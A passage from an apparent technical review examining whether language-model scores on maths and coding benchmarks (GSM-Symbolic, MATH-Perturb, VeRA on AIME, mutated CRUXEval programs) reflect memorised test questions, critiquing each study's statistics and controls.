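Two of those four results also rest on doubtful data. In the study's table, five base models have exactly the same variant score and standard deviation as their instruction-tuned versions, so it looks as if one result was entered for both models in each pair. One of the five is Gemma 7B, whose fall from 50.0% to 25.6% is the largest in the table. When other researchers reran it in 2026, its score went from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama 3 8B, another of the five, had apparently gained 13.6 points in the original study but lost 7.6 in the rerun.

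Ivanova and colleagues show that the variation among the 50 tests is also unsurprising, because chance would produce at least as much if every answer were an independent draw. For most models, chance would produce more variation on the harder versions, because scores near 50% vary more by chance than scores near 90%.

They did find some evidence of a general decline when they looked at several models together. They used seven models, each from a different family, because results from a base model and its tuned version are far from independent. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Even these results may overstate the evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would score higher on them.

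In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions but reject the assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understands a problem should get it right under new names if and only if it got the original right. Its score would then hardly vary, but Gemma 2 9B did not behave this way.

This is a fair point about consistency, but it does not show that scores fall, because an inconsistent model can have the same average score on old and new questions.

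### Giving each question its own difficulty

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they could not account for which answers came from which template. This matters because a model's answers to the 50 variants of a template tend to be right or wrong together. If a model cannot handle the toy problem, it will probably get most of the 50 variants wrong, so they provide much less information than 50 independent questions. On the other hand, the originals and the variants share their templates, so an analysis can compare each original with its own variants.

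The researchers who reran the models in 2026 used a mixed-effects model, which does both. For each language model, it estimates the probability p of a correct answer like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u_q

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The last term, u_q, is the random effect, which adjusts for how easy question q is for this language model. An original and its 50 variants have the same u_q.

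The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, e^b, where 1 means no change. Phi-2's odds ratio was 0.23. If it had an 80% chance of solving an original question (odds of 4 to 1), it would have a 48% chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.92 to 1).

The rerun covered 20 of the 25 models. Eight scored significantly worse at the 5% level, and none scored significantly better. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

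The other falls may still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but a fall of typical size is hard to establish for any single model with 100 original questions. The median fall was 5.8 points, almost the same as in the original study, but individual models' scores differed from the published ones by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants, perhaps because of changes in model versions or small differences in the prompts.

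### Larger numbers

The general decline could simply be due to larger numbers, which make arithmetic errors more likely. In the toy template, the original total of 62 and the original answer of 14 both lie outside the allowed ranges, so the template cannot produce the original problem. Its smallest possible answer is 85. On the rerun's Valeria variant, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 first made an arithmetic error, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then misunderstood the problem, subtracting 238 from 158 and answering that the problem contained an error.

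Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in simple additions and applied those error rates to this template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one of the 100 templates, chosen because it was the one shown in the paper.

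Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they kept the numbers close to the originals and that the slight increase hardly matters. They extracted the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem that takes four calculations, though, this difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain roughly 2 of the model's 7.9 lost points.

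The 2026 rerun compared the whole numbers in all the original questions with those in the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that, at some cutoff, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. The difference is highly statistically significant.

The researchers then added a term for large numbers to their statistical model. The table shows the eight language models with significant falls, before any correction for multiple tests.

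| Model | Accuracy, originals → variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for numbers | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 → 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 69.0 → 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 55.0 → 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
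| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0 → 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 → 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Adjusting for the size of the numbers makes the result non-significant in four of the eight cases, but those four effects do not all disappear. The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini shrinks by about half. The estimates for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B barely change, but enough that they are no longer significant at the 5% level. Larger numbers therefore explain some of the decline, but for several models most of it remains.

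### Looking for the causes model by model

The researchers also gave the eight models four other prompts. Two asked for the solution in a different written layout, and two asked for a Python function, so that the computer did the arithmetic.

Phi-2 showed no consistent drop when it wrote code. Its score rose from 63.0% on the originals to 66.6% on the variants with one code prompt, and fell from 66.0% to 63.8% with the other. Without code, it apparently could often work out what to calculate but got the calculation wrong, which is a weakness but not evidence that it had memorised the questions.

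Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral seem more likely to be reusing familiar patterns. With the standard prompt, larger numbers had no significant effect on either model, yet both did worse on the variants. With every other prompt, their drops in accuracy were no longer significant. One prompt, which told the model to list the given quantities before solving, raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants but only from 69.0% to 72.0% on the originals. The model could evidently solve many of the variants, but with the standard prompt it had some advantage on the originals.

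Familiarity with the originals would explain this, and the researchers found no other explanation for these two models. But this is an argument by elimination, and with 100 originals, a few lucky answers would change the result. The researchers also could not rule out that the models are very sensitive to formatting.

Llama 3 8B's results are harder to interpret because it often produced no answer with the two new written layouts, and its accuracy on the original questions fell to 21% and 16%.

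The rerun included no closed models, no newer models and none with more than 30 billion parameters. Neither study tested a model known to be clean, or a clean model before and after training on the original questions. The size of the drop caused by familiarity is therefore still unknown, even for the small models of 2024.

### The irrelevant clauses, checked for relevance

Ivanova and colleagues found that every model's drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant, so small samples cannot explain the results. The doubt about GSM-NoOp concerns the clauses it adds to the problems.

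In one of the published examples, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, since giving food away does not change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. But the problem makes the donation a condition of the question, so a person might well assume that it affects the answer.

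Researchers tested how much this matters in a separate rerun in March 2026. Apple had released the ordinary variants but not the ones with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers made their own. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 add a clause to each in the style of the published examples. This gave 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

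It passed only 117 of the 945. In one clause that passed, a discount applies to purchases of 50 or more, but the customer is buying fewer. In one that failed, some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

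GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the rerun used the version from August 2024, whereas a newer model might have passed because it was better. Since the August version also handled clearly irrelevant clauses, much of its original 32-point loss may have come from ambiguous problems. This assumes that the new clauses resemble Apple's, which nobody outside Apple can check, but the similar falls on the unaudited questions make the assumption plausible.

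The audit is weakened by its reliance on a language model as judge. If language models tend to misclassify irrelevant clauses as relevant, the auditor may have rejected exactly the clauses that expose the problem. It rejected one about last month's sale price, which many people would know to ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and passed 36%, while GPT-5.5 passed 12%. Their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which reduces the concern, but no human panel has checked the clauses. With 117 questions, a real loss of a few points could also go unnoticed.

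### What survives of the original claim

The decline on new names and numbers is probably real for the small open models of 2024. It appeared at nearly the same size in two separate runs, and it fits the lower scores of several small models on GSM1k. Larger numbers account for part of it. Familiarity with the original questions plausibly explains some of the rest, most likely for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral. As Mirzadeh and colleagues said, these models were also inconsistent, which a score from a single set of 100 questions does not show.

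The broader claim about reasoning has held up poorly. Even in the original study, GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points with new names and numbers, and o1-preview scored about as well with two extra clauses as with none. The main evidence against the strongest models came from adding irrelevant clauses, but a model that treats such a clause as a hint is not necessarily failing to reason.

Results from newer frontier models don't support the claim on this kind of test. Cheng and colleagues tried 16 of them on fresh variants of GSM8K problems, and they did slightly better on the variants than on the originals. Some mid-sized open models still seem to have trouble. When an algorithm changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B lost between 12 and 26 points, though most scores on two simpler sets of word problems stayed near or above 98%. Those losses are drops in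 conditional accuracy. If that means counting only problems the model had already solved, the score starts at 100% and can only go down, so some of the loss would appear even in a model that had never seen GSM8K.

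## Competition mathematics: MATH-Perturb and VeRA

The strongest models now solve nearly all grade-school problems, whether or not they have seen them, so new versions of GSM8K are of little use for testing those models. Memory can help more on competition problems, because a model that can't work out a solution may still recall one. MATH-Perturb and VeRA both rework such problems. For MATH-Perturb, people edited each problem by hand so that its usual solution no longer worked. In VeRA, a language model writes the question templates, so producing new questions takes much less work.

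### Edits that break the old method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels. Twelve doctoral students made two separate edits to each problem, one simple and one hard, changing as little of the text as possible. The original solution method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one, which requires a different and usually more difficult method. Both edits change the answer, and a second annotator checked each new answer.

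In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three, picked at random, give presentations. The problem asks for the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups qualify, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a random order, and the first and third presenters must both have sat next to the second. The person in the middle seat must therefore also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

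Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all now old. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them.

| Model | Originals | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

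Every model did worse on the hard edits than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. (The abstract gives falls of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, but those start from the simple edits. From the originals, the falls are 15.8 and 14.3.)

MATH has an official training portion, which developers are free to use, and a test portion, which they are not supposed to train on. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the training portion and 115 from the test portion. Averaged over the 18 models, the simple edit lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the training problems and by 0.1 points on the test problems. The difference was most extreme for MetaMath, which fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems.

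The hard edits lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on the training portion and 18.2 on the test portion. The same people edited both portions in the same way, so the edits should have made both harder by about the same amount. The difference between the two drops is therefore decent evidence of a familiarity effect, though a small one for most models. Most of the decline on each portion must have another cause, and the obvious one is that the new problems are harder.

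### Remembering an answer and remembering a method

The two edits separate two kinds of memory:

| What the model can do | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recall the method | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Work out which method applies | Right | Right | Right |

Huang and colleagues looked for the second pattern by reading the models' wrong answers. On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the order of the presenters, followed the original solution and answered 1/12. It failed half of 20 attempts, and 30% of those failures were this error. In another pair, the original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the hard edit asks only for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10.

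The researchers inspected 20 errors and estimate that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so small a sample, the true figure for o1-mini could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Classifying the errors also takes judgement, because a solver who had never seen the original problem could still overlook the order of the presenters.

Recalled answers were much rarer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the wrong answers to the hard edits matched the original problem's answer, and the highest share for any model was 16%.

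Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple edits and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. With o1-mini, accuracy on the hard edits stayed at 78.5%, because 24 problems went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The researchers think the example misled the model on the problems it newly got wrong. That is plausible, but when a model samples its answers, some will change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right on any second run, and the researchers did not measure how many.

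People disagree about whether a remembered method should count as contamination, since a student who learns a method and applies it to new numbers has learned some mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) argues that altered problems do not fully remove contamination because they rely on the same reasoning patterns as the originals, and it tests models on newly held competitions instead. If this is right, resampling numbers can only remove the benefit of remembered answers. Hard edits also reduce the benefit of remembered methods, but they make the problems more difficult too, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much those methods had helped.

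A model can get some variants right by remembering the original answer. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, and wrote programs that vary 100 of them. For 63 of the 100, the variants change the variable names and wording but keep the same answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 51% of the 100 originals and 43% of the variants. (The abstract gives a fall of 19.6 points, which does not match the paper's table.) When the researchers fine-tuned a model to simulate contamination, its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. The unchanged answers may partly explain why accuracy still rose on the variants.

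### How VeRA turns a problem into a program

People wrote the templates for GSM-Symbolic and Putnam-AXIOM one by one. Cheng and colleagues, at ByteDance and Princeton, had GPT-5 do this work for whole benchmarks. VeRA makes an "equivalent" variant, which keeps the seed's calculation, in five steps:

1. GPT-5, in the role of "teacher", writes a template for the question, a generator that draws values for its slots, and a program that computes the answer.
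2. The answer program runs on the seed's own values. It has to return the seed's known answer.
3. The generator draws new values. The answer program checks that they are allowed and computes the new answer.
4. The new values go into the template, and a language model checks the finished question for contradictions and ambiguity.
5. If any check fails, GPT-5 receives the error as feedback and tries again, with up to 20 proposals per seed.

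If no proposal passes, the set simply repeats the seed. If one does pass, the program can produce and label as many new questions as the evaluator wants. VeRA can also make "hardened" variants, which change the calculation. The paper illustrates both with a toy problem:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? | 3 |
| Equivalent | Alice has n apples and gives k to Bob. How many remain? | n − k |
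| Hardened | Alice gives Bob k of n apples, then buys m more. How many does Alice have? | n − k + m |

The generator draws whole numbers k and n with 0 < k < n < 100, plus an m between 0 and 100 for the hardened version. It can also change the names.

The check in step 2 catches many mistakes, but a wrong program can pass it. In the apples problem, a program that returned k + 1 would also give 3 for the seed.

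Hardened variants have no known answer to check against, so GPT-5 judges them. It is given each new question five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one, and judges whether each answer is correct. A candidate passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right. Random guessing would pass 19% of candidates, so the filter is fairly loose. In a trial on 50 problems that people had checked, the filter wrongly accepted one candidate and wrongly rejected three.

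For a tougher set called H Pro, GPT-5 also ranks up to five hardened candidates for each seed by difficulty and keeps the top-ranked one.

### Costs and audits

Writing the programs cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and about $11 per problem for the AIME, a US high-school competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The human-written GSM1k cost about $149 per problem, and new versions of its problems cannot be generated automatically.

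GPT-5 produced a working program for every GSM8K problem and for all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It did so for 89 of the 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set from ByteDance, and the other 11 were left unchanged.

Six auditors with doctoral training in science or mathematics solved the new competition questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 220 equivalent items, but eleven of these were the repeated Beyond-AIME seeds, so the real result is 209 out of 209. With no errors in a sample of that size, the error rate is probably below 1.4%, or below 2.0% if variants of the same seed count as one case because they share a program.

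Hardened candidates had more faults, and the auditors initially accepted 1,733 of 2,299 (75.4%). Some answer programs mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, some questions could be read two ways, and some draws made the problem trivial. Repairs raised the usable share to 95.1%. Hardened variants needed review before going into a test, though new equivalent variants probably did not.

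The auditors checked that each question was clear, that its answer was right, and that equivalent variants kept the seed's calculation. They did not measure whether a variant was as hard as its seed.

### Sixteen models on old and fresh problems

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and ByteDance's own Seed. Each model answered every question five times. The table gives average accuracy across all the models.

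| Benchmark | Seeds | Accuracy on seeds (%) | Accuracy on equivalent variants (%) | Change (points) | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 | 1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 | 16 |

The researchers chose these benchmarks because they differ in difficulty and in how widely they have circulated. GSM8K is widely circulated but easy enough for models to solve without memorization. Models have had less chance to memorize Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. Scores fall clearly only on the AIME, which is both hard and well known. The drop is twice as large for AIME 2024, which has been public for a year longer than AIME 2025.

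To estimate the familiarity drop, Cheng and colleagues use Beyond-AIME as a control. In their argument, the fall on each benchmark has two parts:

fall on AIME 2024 = familiarity drop + added difficulty = 14.21

fall on Beyond-AIME = added difficulty = 1.04

If VeRA adds the same difficulty to both benchmarks, subtracting the Beyond-AIME drop leaves a familiarity drop of 14.21 − 1.04 = 13.17 points. The VeRA paper reports this as 13.2 points, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 16.4. The 11 repeated seeds make little difference, because even if the whole Beyond-AIME drop came from the other 89 problems, the drop on those problems would be about 1.2 points and the familiarity drop would be 13.0. The same subtraction for AIME 2025 gives about 6 points.

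This goes a step further than the GSM-Symbolic study, which had no comparison set to show how much difficulty the templates added.

The researchers also repeated the AIME test with two other teachers. With variants by Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025. With variants by Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 15.1 and 6.3. The pattern is therefore not specific to variants written by GPT-5. However, the researchers did not report a new Beyond-AIME control for these teachers, so they replicated the falls in accuracy but not the subtraction of the control.

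Fresh variants also changed the ranking of the models. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on AIME 2024 to twelfth on the variants, although only 3.6 points, or about two questions out of 60, separated fourth place from twelfth there. The result for MiniMax M2 is harder to dismiss, because it lost 29.0 points on AIME 2024, twice the average, and also had the largest loss on AIME 2025.

### Thirty problems, however many models

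The study's intervals are calculated across the 16 models, so they do not account for chance in the choice of problems. As with GSM-Symbolic, every model was tested on the same small set, here 30 problems a year, so a few unusually hard variants would lower all 16 scores at once. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which also uses AIME problems, calculates its intervals across problems for a similar reason, since repeating a problem does not increase the number of different problems tested.

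The published averages do not show how the fall is spread over the problems, so here is an invented case. Suppose that a quarter of the AIME 2024 problems lost 57 points each and the rest did not change. The average fall would be about 14 points, as in the study. Its standard error over the 30 problems would be

57 × √(0.25 × 0.75) / √30 ≈ 4.5

and the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 23 points. The fall on AIME 2024 would still be significant. The gap of 7 points between the two AIME years would not be if the 2025 fall were spread in a similar way. Extra teachers help with odd variants, but they do not add any seeds.

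### Are the new problems harder?

The subtraction works only if the variants make AIME and Beyond-AIME harder by the same amount. The models started from very different scores, 84% on AIME and 58% on Beyond-AIME, but this difference would normally work in the study's favour. If added difficulty alone had caused the fall on AIME 2024, the same change in the odds of a correct answer would have lowered the Beyond-AIME score by about 20 points, but it fell by only 1.

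More importantly, new numbers may affect the two sets differently. Beyond-AIME was much harder for GPT-5 to convert, with its first proposal passing for 63 of the 100 problems, compared with 29 of 30 for AIME 2024. The 89 problems it eventually converted may be the ones whose numbers are easiest to change without making the problem harder. Cheng and colleagues found that the edits were similar in size for the two AIME years, but they point out that edit size measures how different a variant is, not how much harder it is to solve.

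The paper's two worked examples illustrate the problem. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 solved a seed problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid. The variant had a 1 × 2 grid, but the model treated it as 2 × 2. A grid that small should not be harder, so the model seems to have carried over the assumption of a square grid from the original. In the other, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, then failed when the shape had 12 corners. The octagon requires analysing cases with up to four corners of one colour, while the new shape requires cases with up to six, which is more work even for a solver who has never seen the octagon. The model got the cases up to four right and made its mistake at five.

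*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), a separate study of the same AIME problems, gives more reason for doubt. It used handwritten templates to vary 24 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 25 of the 30 from 2025. For four frontier models of the time, average accuracy over the variants fell by about 4 points for 2024 and 6.5 for 2025. Even if the unconverted problems diluted these figures, the true falls would be only about 5 and 8 points. The fall for 2024 is much smaller than in VeRA, and 2025 has the larger fall, which is the reverse of VeRA's result.

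ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Thinking appears to be in both studies, though possibly in different versions. On AIME 2024 it lost 13.3 points with VeRA's variants and 4.8 with the hand-written ones. On AIME 2025 it lost 4.7 points with VeRA's variants and 6.4 with the hand-written ones. If familiarity with the 2024 seeds had added 13 points to this model's score, it should lose about that much on any equally hard set of fresh variants. Unless the testing conditions differed a lot, the size of the drop depends heavily on who writes the variants and which numbers they allow.

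### Other evidence that models know the AIME

Independent evidence also indicates that AIME 2024 scores are inflated. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results. The discrepancy was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a less prominent competition. This method doesn't use rewritten problems, so badly chosen replacement numbers can't affect its results.

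AIME 2025 was not perfectly clean either. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of its problems had already appeared online in a similar form, although most of the 8 were easy.

Models should be even more familiar with older problems. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), the training data of DAPO, a reinforcement-learning system for reasoning, overlap with nearly all the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 but with none from 2024 or 2025. *ThinkBench* (2025) also compared models' scores on original and reworked problems, and the gap was small for AIME 2024 but larger for 500 AIME problems from earlier years. Cheng and colleagues had 265 problems from 1983 to 2001 but made only hardened variants of them, so VeRA has not yet been used to test this prediction.

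Some familiarity with AIME 2024 is therefore likely. The 13.2-point figure is much less certain, because it may partly reflect difficulty that the Beyond-AIME control did not detect.

The GSM8K control has its own weakness because some GSM8K problems have label errors or unclear wording, which VeRA's rewriting seems to remove. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original problems but only 10 of the variants. These fixes could raise accuracy by about a point and hide an equal drop from lost familiarity. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, whose results were erratic throughout the study, also pulled down the average. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.9 points.

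### GPT-5 as builder, judge and examinee

GPT-5 wrote the variants, judged the hardened ones and was also one of the models tested. Its score fell by 15.3 points on the equivalent variants of AIME 2024, slightly more than the average drop, so it showed no sign of an advantage on its own questions there.

GPT-5 may have an advantage on the hardened variants. On Beyond-AIME, it rose from 68.0% on the seeds to 77.6% on the hardened candidates, the largest gain of any model, while the average barely changed. This could be chance, or it could be because each candidate had to have an answer that GPT-5 could tell from nearby wrong ones, which favours problems that GPT-5 understands. Cheng and colleagues list the reliance on GPT-5 among the study's limitations and suggest trying other models in these roles.

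### A test that could settle the question

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in accuracy on fresh variants cannot confirm contamination, so they propose also running VeRA on two sets of problems, an older set and one published after every tested model had finished training. If familiarity explains the fall, accuracy should fall only on the older set. A fall on the new set as well would mean that the variants are harder than the originals.

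This is a good design because each set serves as its own baseline. Comparing scores on problems from before and after a model's cutoff date is less reliable, since the newer problems may be harder. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) made such a comparison for competition proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about one point higher (out of seven) on the older problems overall, but in some competitions it scored higher on the newer ones.

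AIME 2026 would be a natural choice for the new set, because all 16 models date from 2025. Several years of problems would be better, since one year's 30 problems are a small sample for detecting a difference of a few points.

### Why hardening made hard problems easier

Hardened variants are meant for benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Here are the average scores on three sources, after the audit and repairs:

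| Source | Seeds (%) | Hardened (%) | H Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 II (14 problems) | 84.9 | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| AMO-Bench | 31.8 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

Hardening worked as intended on the AIME problems. Seven models had scored at least 90% on the seeds, but none scored above 79% on H Pro. However, the plain hardened variants were barely harder than fresh equivalent variants, on which the models averaged 70.25% across all of AIME 2024. Most of the extra difficulty came from choosing the hardest of several candidates.

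The "hardened" version of AMO-Bench, a set of 50 olympiad problems, was considerably easier than the original. Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, AMO-Bench includes only problems that strong models found difficult, so a new problem on the same theme is likely to be closer to average difficulty. Second, a program has to produce the answer to each new problem. If it can do so by trying every case, a model may be able to do the same, without the clever insight an olympiad problem may require. Third, the GPT-5 judge tends to reject the hardest candidates because it cannot distinguish their right answers from wrong ones. On Beyond-AIME, it rejected 44% of the candidates whose code had worked.

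Across these three sources and the AIME problems from 1983 to 2001, the hardened score was roughly 30 + 0.47 × the seed score. The two scores are equal at about 57%, so the method makes a benchmark easier if its seed score is below that and harder if it is above. The line is fitted to only four sources, and a stronger teacher or judge might move the 57% point.

The need for a program also limits which benchmarks VeRA can renew. The method suits competition problems with numerical answers, and Cheng and colleagues expect it to extend to logic puzzles, quantitative science and reasoning about code. Proofs and conceptual questions have no answer that a short program can compute. The researchers also tried the method on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, using language models instead of programs to check the answers. Average accuracy was 79.3% on the seeds and 79.4% on the variants,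 but labels checked this way are less trustworthy than computed ones, and the researchers did not use the result as a control.

### How to report the scores

Cheng and colleagues recommend that evaluators who use such programs do the following:

- Report accuracy on the seeds and on equivalent variants side by side.
- Add a measure of robustness, such as the change in accuracy or how often a model that solves a seed also solves its variants.
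- Include control benchmarks that help to separate familiarity from the effects of rewriting.
- Where models have nearly solved the seeds, add results on audited H Pro problems.
- If the programs have also produced training data, document this and keep some material back for testing.

These are sensible rules, though they should also require intervals that account for the number of problems. The last rule relates to the two kinds of memory. If an evaluator holds back only new draws from programs the model has trained on, the model has already seen the same calculation with other numbers, so a high score may only mean that it has memorised the method. Holding back whole programs also tests whether the model can do a calculation it has not trained on.

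## Programming tests: mutated programs, rewritten tasks and SWE-bench

VeRA depends on a program that can compute the answer to each new question. In programming tests, such a program usually exists already. Some tests ask the model what a function returns, and an evaluator can find the answer by running the function. Others ask the model to write code, and automatic tests run that code on sample inputs. Two programs can also look different but do the same thing, so an evaluator can change the text of a question without changing its reference answer.

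Here is an invented function that returns the first even number in a list, or −1 if there is none:

```python
def first_even(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            return n
    return -1
```

Here it is again with new names, a different kind of loop, numbers written as sums and a condition that is always true:

```python
def f(QzB):
    kTw = 31 - 31
    while kTw < len(QzB):
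        if QzB[kTw] % 2 == 0 and (8 > 6 or 8 < 6):
            return QzB[kTw]
        kTw = kTw + (21 - 20)
    return 4 - 5
```

For the list 3, 8, 5, 6, both versions return 8. A model that memorised the first version might not recognise the second, but the second is also harder to follow for anyone who has seen neither. The two also behave differently on some inputs. A Python generator produces values one at a time and has no length, so it works with the first version but crashes the second.

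### Mutated programs

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied five such changes, called mutations, to four benchmarks. In CRUXEval, the model has to predict what each of 800 short functions returns for a given input. In the other three (Avatar, CodeNet and TransCoder), it has to translate Python to Java. Two mutations rename variables, one to var1, var2 and so on, the other to random strings. The rest write numbers as sums, convert between for loops and while loops, and add conditions that don't affect what the program does.

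The ten models, all now old, were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and eight from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. The table gives CRUXEval accuracy in percent for five of them. The last column combines the three mutations before it.

| Model | Original | Random names | Numbers as sums | Loops swapped | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 45.9 |
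| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 65.5 | 63.0 | 40.3 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 52.1 | 34.5 | 47.6 | 31.3 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 33.1 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 |

On CodeNet, combined mutations lowered accuracy by as much as 50.6 points. Guan and colleagues take these drops as evidence that the method works, but they did not control for added difficulty. On CRUXEval, renaming lowered accuracy by less than 3 points for every model outside the StarCoder2 family, although it removes the most recognisable part of a memorised function. For most models, writing numbers as sums lowered accuracy more than any other single mutation, but this adds arithmetic to the task.

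The comparison also exaggerates some of the falls, because Guan and colleagues scored each mutation only on the programs it could change but compared the result with accuracy on the whole benchmark. For example, only 306 of the 800 CRUXEval functions contain a for loop. If functions with loops are harder to trace than others, accuracy on those 306 would be lower even without mutation. This problem has little effect on the renaming results, because renaming applies to 785 of the 800 functions.

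The mutations also changed some rankings. On the original CodeNet, the three Qwen2.5-Coder models ranked in order of size, with 92.7% for the 32B model, 86.3% for the 14B and 84.1% for the 7B. One combination of mutations reversed the order, with 63.7% for the 32B, 69.9% for the 14B and 73.5% for the 7B. With another, the 14B model came first with 58.9% and the 32B second with 58.2%. The researchers suggest that contamination may have distorted the original ranking. However, the percentages in the second case fit a test of 56 programs with five answers each, so the top two models were two answers apart out of 280. The full reversal seems to rest on 93 programs, and a 10-point gap on so few could still be chance.

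### Whether mutation recovers the clean score

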